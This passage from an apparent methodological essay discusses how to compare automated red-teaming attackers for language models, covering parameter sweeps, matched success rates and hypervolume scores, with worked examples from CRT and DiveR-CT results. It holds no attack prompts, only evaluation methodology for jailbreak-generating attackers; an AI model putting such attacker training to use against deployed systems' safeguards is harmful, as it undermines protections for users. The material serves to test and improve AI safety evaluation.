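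Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. The ordinary model beat the GANs throughout the range, on both the oracle test and real news text. A related method called cooperative training roughly matched it on the oracle test. They also found that a generator's output became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began. The GANs' higher quality had come at least partly from moving to a less diverse operating point, which the ordinary model could reach by lowering its temperature.

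The researchers also tried 300 combinations of settings for their own GAN, which lost, and only a sixth as many for the ordinary model, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the result. Red-teaming studies seldom tune a rival method more than the one they favor.

The result of a full sweep still depends on the chosen measures. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same procedure with a newer GAN. The GAN did slightly better than the ordinary model on one measure that combines quality and diversity, but the ordinary model's text appeared more diverse on another pair of measures.

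### Sweeping the settings

In red teaming, a sweep means running each method at several settings and drawing a curve for each method. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better whatever balance the tester wants. If the curves cross, each method is better over part of the range. A tester who runs each method at only one setting cannot tell these cases apart.

The main obstacle to comparing methods at several operating points is the amount of training required. Sampling temperature can change after training, but changing a novelty weight or a constraint threshold usually means training a new attacker. OpenAI trained 15 attackers for its jailbreak test, three for each of five methods, and would have needed 75 to cover five settings per method with the same number of runs.

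Varying the temperature would be a partial sweep that takes less compute. Beutel and colleagues tested their attackers at temperature zero, where an attacker always writes the same attack for the same input, so all its variety has to come from the goals and the record of earlier attempts. Raising the temperature would show whether vanilla training's diversity of 0.02 is due to the attacker alone or partly to how OpenAI sampled from it. It would probably not close the whole gap, since it did not in Hong and colleagues' tests.

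Caccia and colleagues also discuss the difficulty of deciding where to stop a sweep. On the news text, they stopped lowering the temperature once the output was so repetitive that a second model could learn no more from it than from a count of single words. A red-teaming sweep needs similar limits, because the ends of a frontier can be an attacker that never succeeds and one that writes only a single prompt.

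A curve also depends on both the method and the setting varied to produce it. Sampling methods that avoid some of temperature's distortions gave the ordinary model a slightly better balance of quality and diversity, but they were slow or allowed only coarse adjustments. A red-teaming method may likewise look weak because the researchers varied the wrong setting.

When results vary between runs, a sweep can also favor a method by luck, since a method tested at ten settings has more chances to produce an unusually good point on the frontier than one tested at three. Researchers can reduce this advantage by giving each method the same number of runs and repeating the best settings with new random seeds.

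### Matching success rates

Testers can use less compute by tuning each method to the same success rate and then comparing diversity. This requires a way to control success and enough trial runs to hit the target. DiveR-CT's threshold controls success more reliably than CRT's weight. Zhao and colleagues matched the two methods' success rates to within a percentage point at the high and middle levels, but the gap was four points at the low level. CRT had lower success and less diversity at that level, so the mismatch does not explain DiveR-CT's lead in diversity.

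Comparing methods at a single matched level can mislead if their trade-off curves cross at another level. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested several ways of choosing each next word from the same GPT-2 model, with five settings for each. People rated nearly 10,000 passages. At equal diversity, the three standard methods produced text of about the same quality over a wide range. At low diversity, nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely words that together make up a set share of the probability, produced better text than the other two. A comparison at a single high level of diversity would have found no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison has to cover a range of levels.

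*Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (2019) similarly finds that the best choice depends strongly on how many errors the user will tolerate. In red teaming, failed prompts correspond to errors. A tester can tolerate many of them if the target is cheap to query and the judge is fast, but not if the tester pays people to check every reply.

Whether success rates match also depends on the judge. Zhao and colleagues' attackers no longer had equal success rates when a second classifier scored them. If that classifier is more accurate, the original comparison was between attackers with unequal success rates.

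### Reducing a curve to one number

Hypervolume summarises a whole set of results. With two aims, it is the area of the region that the results dominate, measured from a reference point that stands for the worst acceptable performance. If a method has results (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) for success and diversity, and the reference point is (0, 0), the area is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.33

The first product is a rectangle under the more successful result, and the second adds the area that only the more diverse result covers. Caccia and colleagues suggest a similar summary, the area under the curve, for readers who need a single score.

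Hypervolume has an advantage over most ways of scoring a set of results because it is Pareto-compliant, as *R2 v2* (2024), a paper on such scores, explains. If one set of results dominates another, its hypervolume is always larger. When neither dominates, the ranking can depend on the reference point, for example when the method above is compared with a rival that has one result, (0.6, 0.5).

| Reference point (success, diversity) | Two extreme results | One balanced result |
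|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| (0.24, 0.15) | 0.063 | 0.126 |

The extreme results win when every success rate has some value to the tester. If the tester has no use for a success rate of 0.3 or lower, the second row applies and the balanced result wins. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar reversal, in which one set leads 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails 48 to 49 with another.

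The last row follows a common rule, also used in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), which sets the reference point for each aim at the lowest value on the combined frontier minus a tenth of the range. This leaves the extreme results very little area. According to *R2 v2*, a distant reference point favours the ends of a frontier, while a close one excludes results outside the region it bounds. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) therefore advises choosing the point to fit the user's preferences, with a distant one for users who care about the extremes. A tester who uses hypervolume still has to choose a balance between attack success and diversity, and setting the reference point is part of that choice.

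Zhao and colleagues' three settings for each method provide a real example. These areas are calculated from their published averages.

| Diversity measure | Reference point (success, diversity) | CRT | DiveR-CT | DiveR-CT's area relative to CRT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, embeddings | (0, 0) | 0.072 | 0.107 | 1.5 times |
| Mean embedding distance | (0, 0) | 0.315 | 0.343 | 1.09 times |
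| Mean embedding distance | (0.4, 0.35) | 0.0056 | 0.0178 | 3.2 times |

DiveR-CT necessarily leads in every row because its run at a threshold of 0.9 has higher averages than all three CRT runs on success and on both embedding measures. But the size of its lead is not very informative, because the same runs can put it 9% or more than 200% ahead, depending on the reference point. These areas also don't account for the spread between runs.

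*Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) warns that hypervolume is also extremely sensitive to poor scaling. Doubling every diversity score doesn't change the ranking of methods if the reference point moves too, because every area doubles. But replacing mean distance with the Vendi score can change which method leads, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

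Adding a result to a set can never reduce its hypervolume, so a method tested at more settings again has an advantage. Two methods whose curves cross can also have the same hypervolume even though one is much better for testers who need high success and the other for testers who need variety. Plotting the individual runs shows where the curves cross and lets each tester apply their own weight or minimum success rate.
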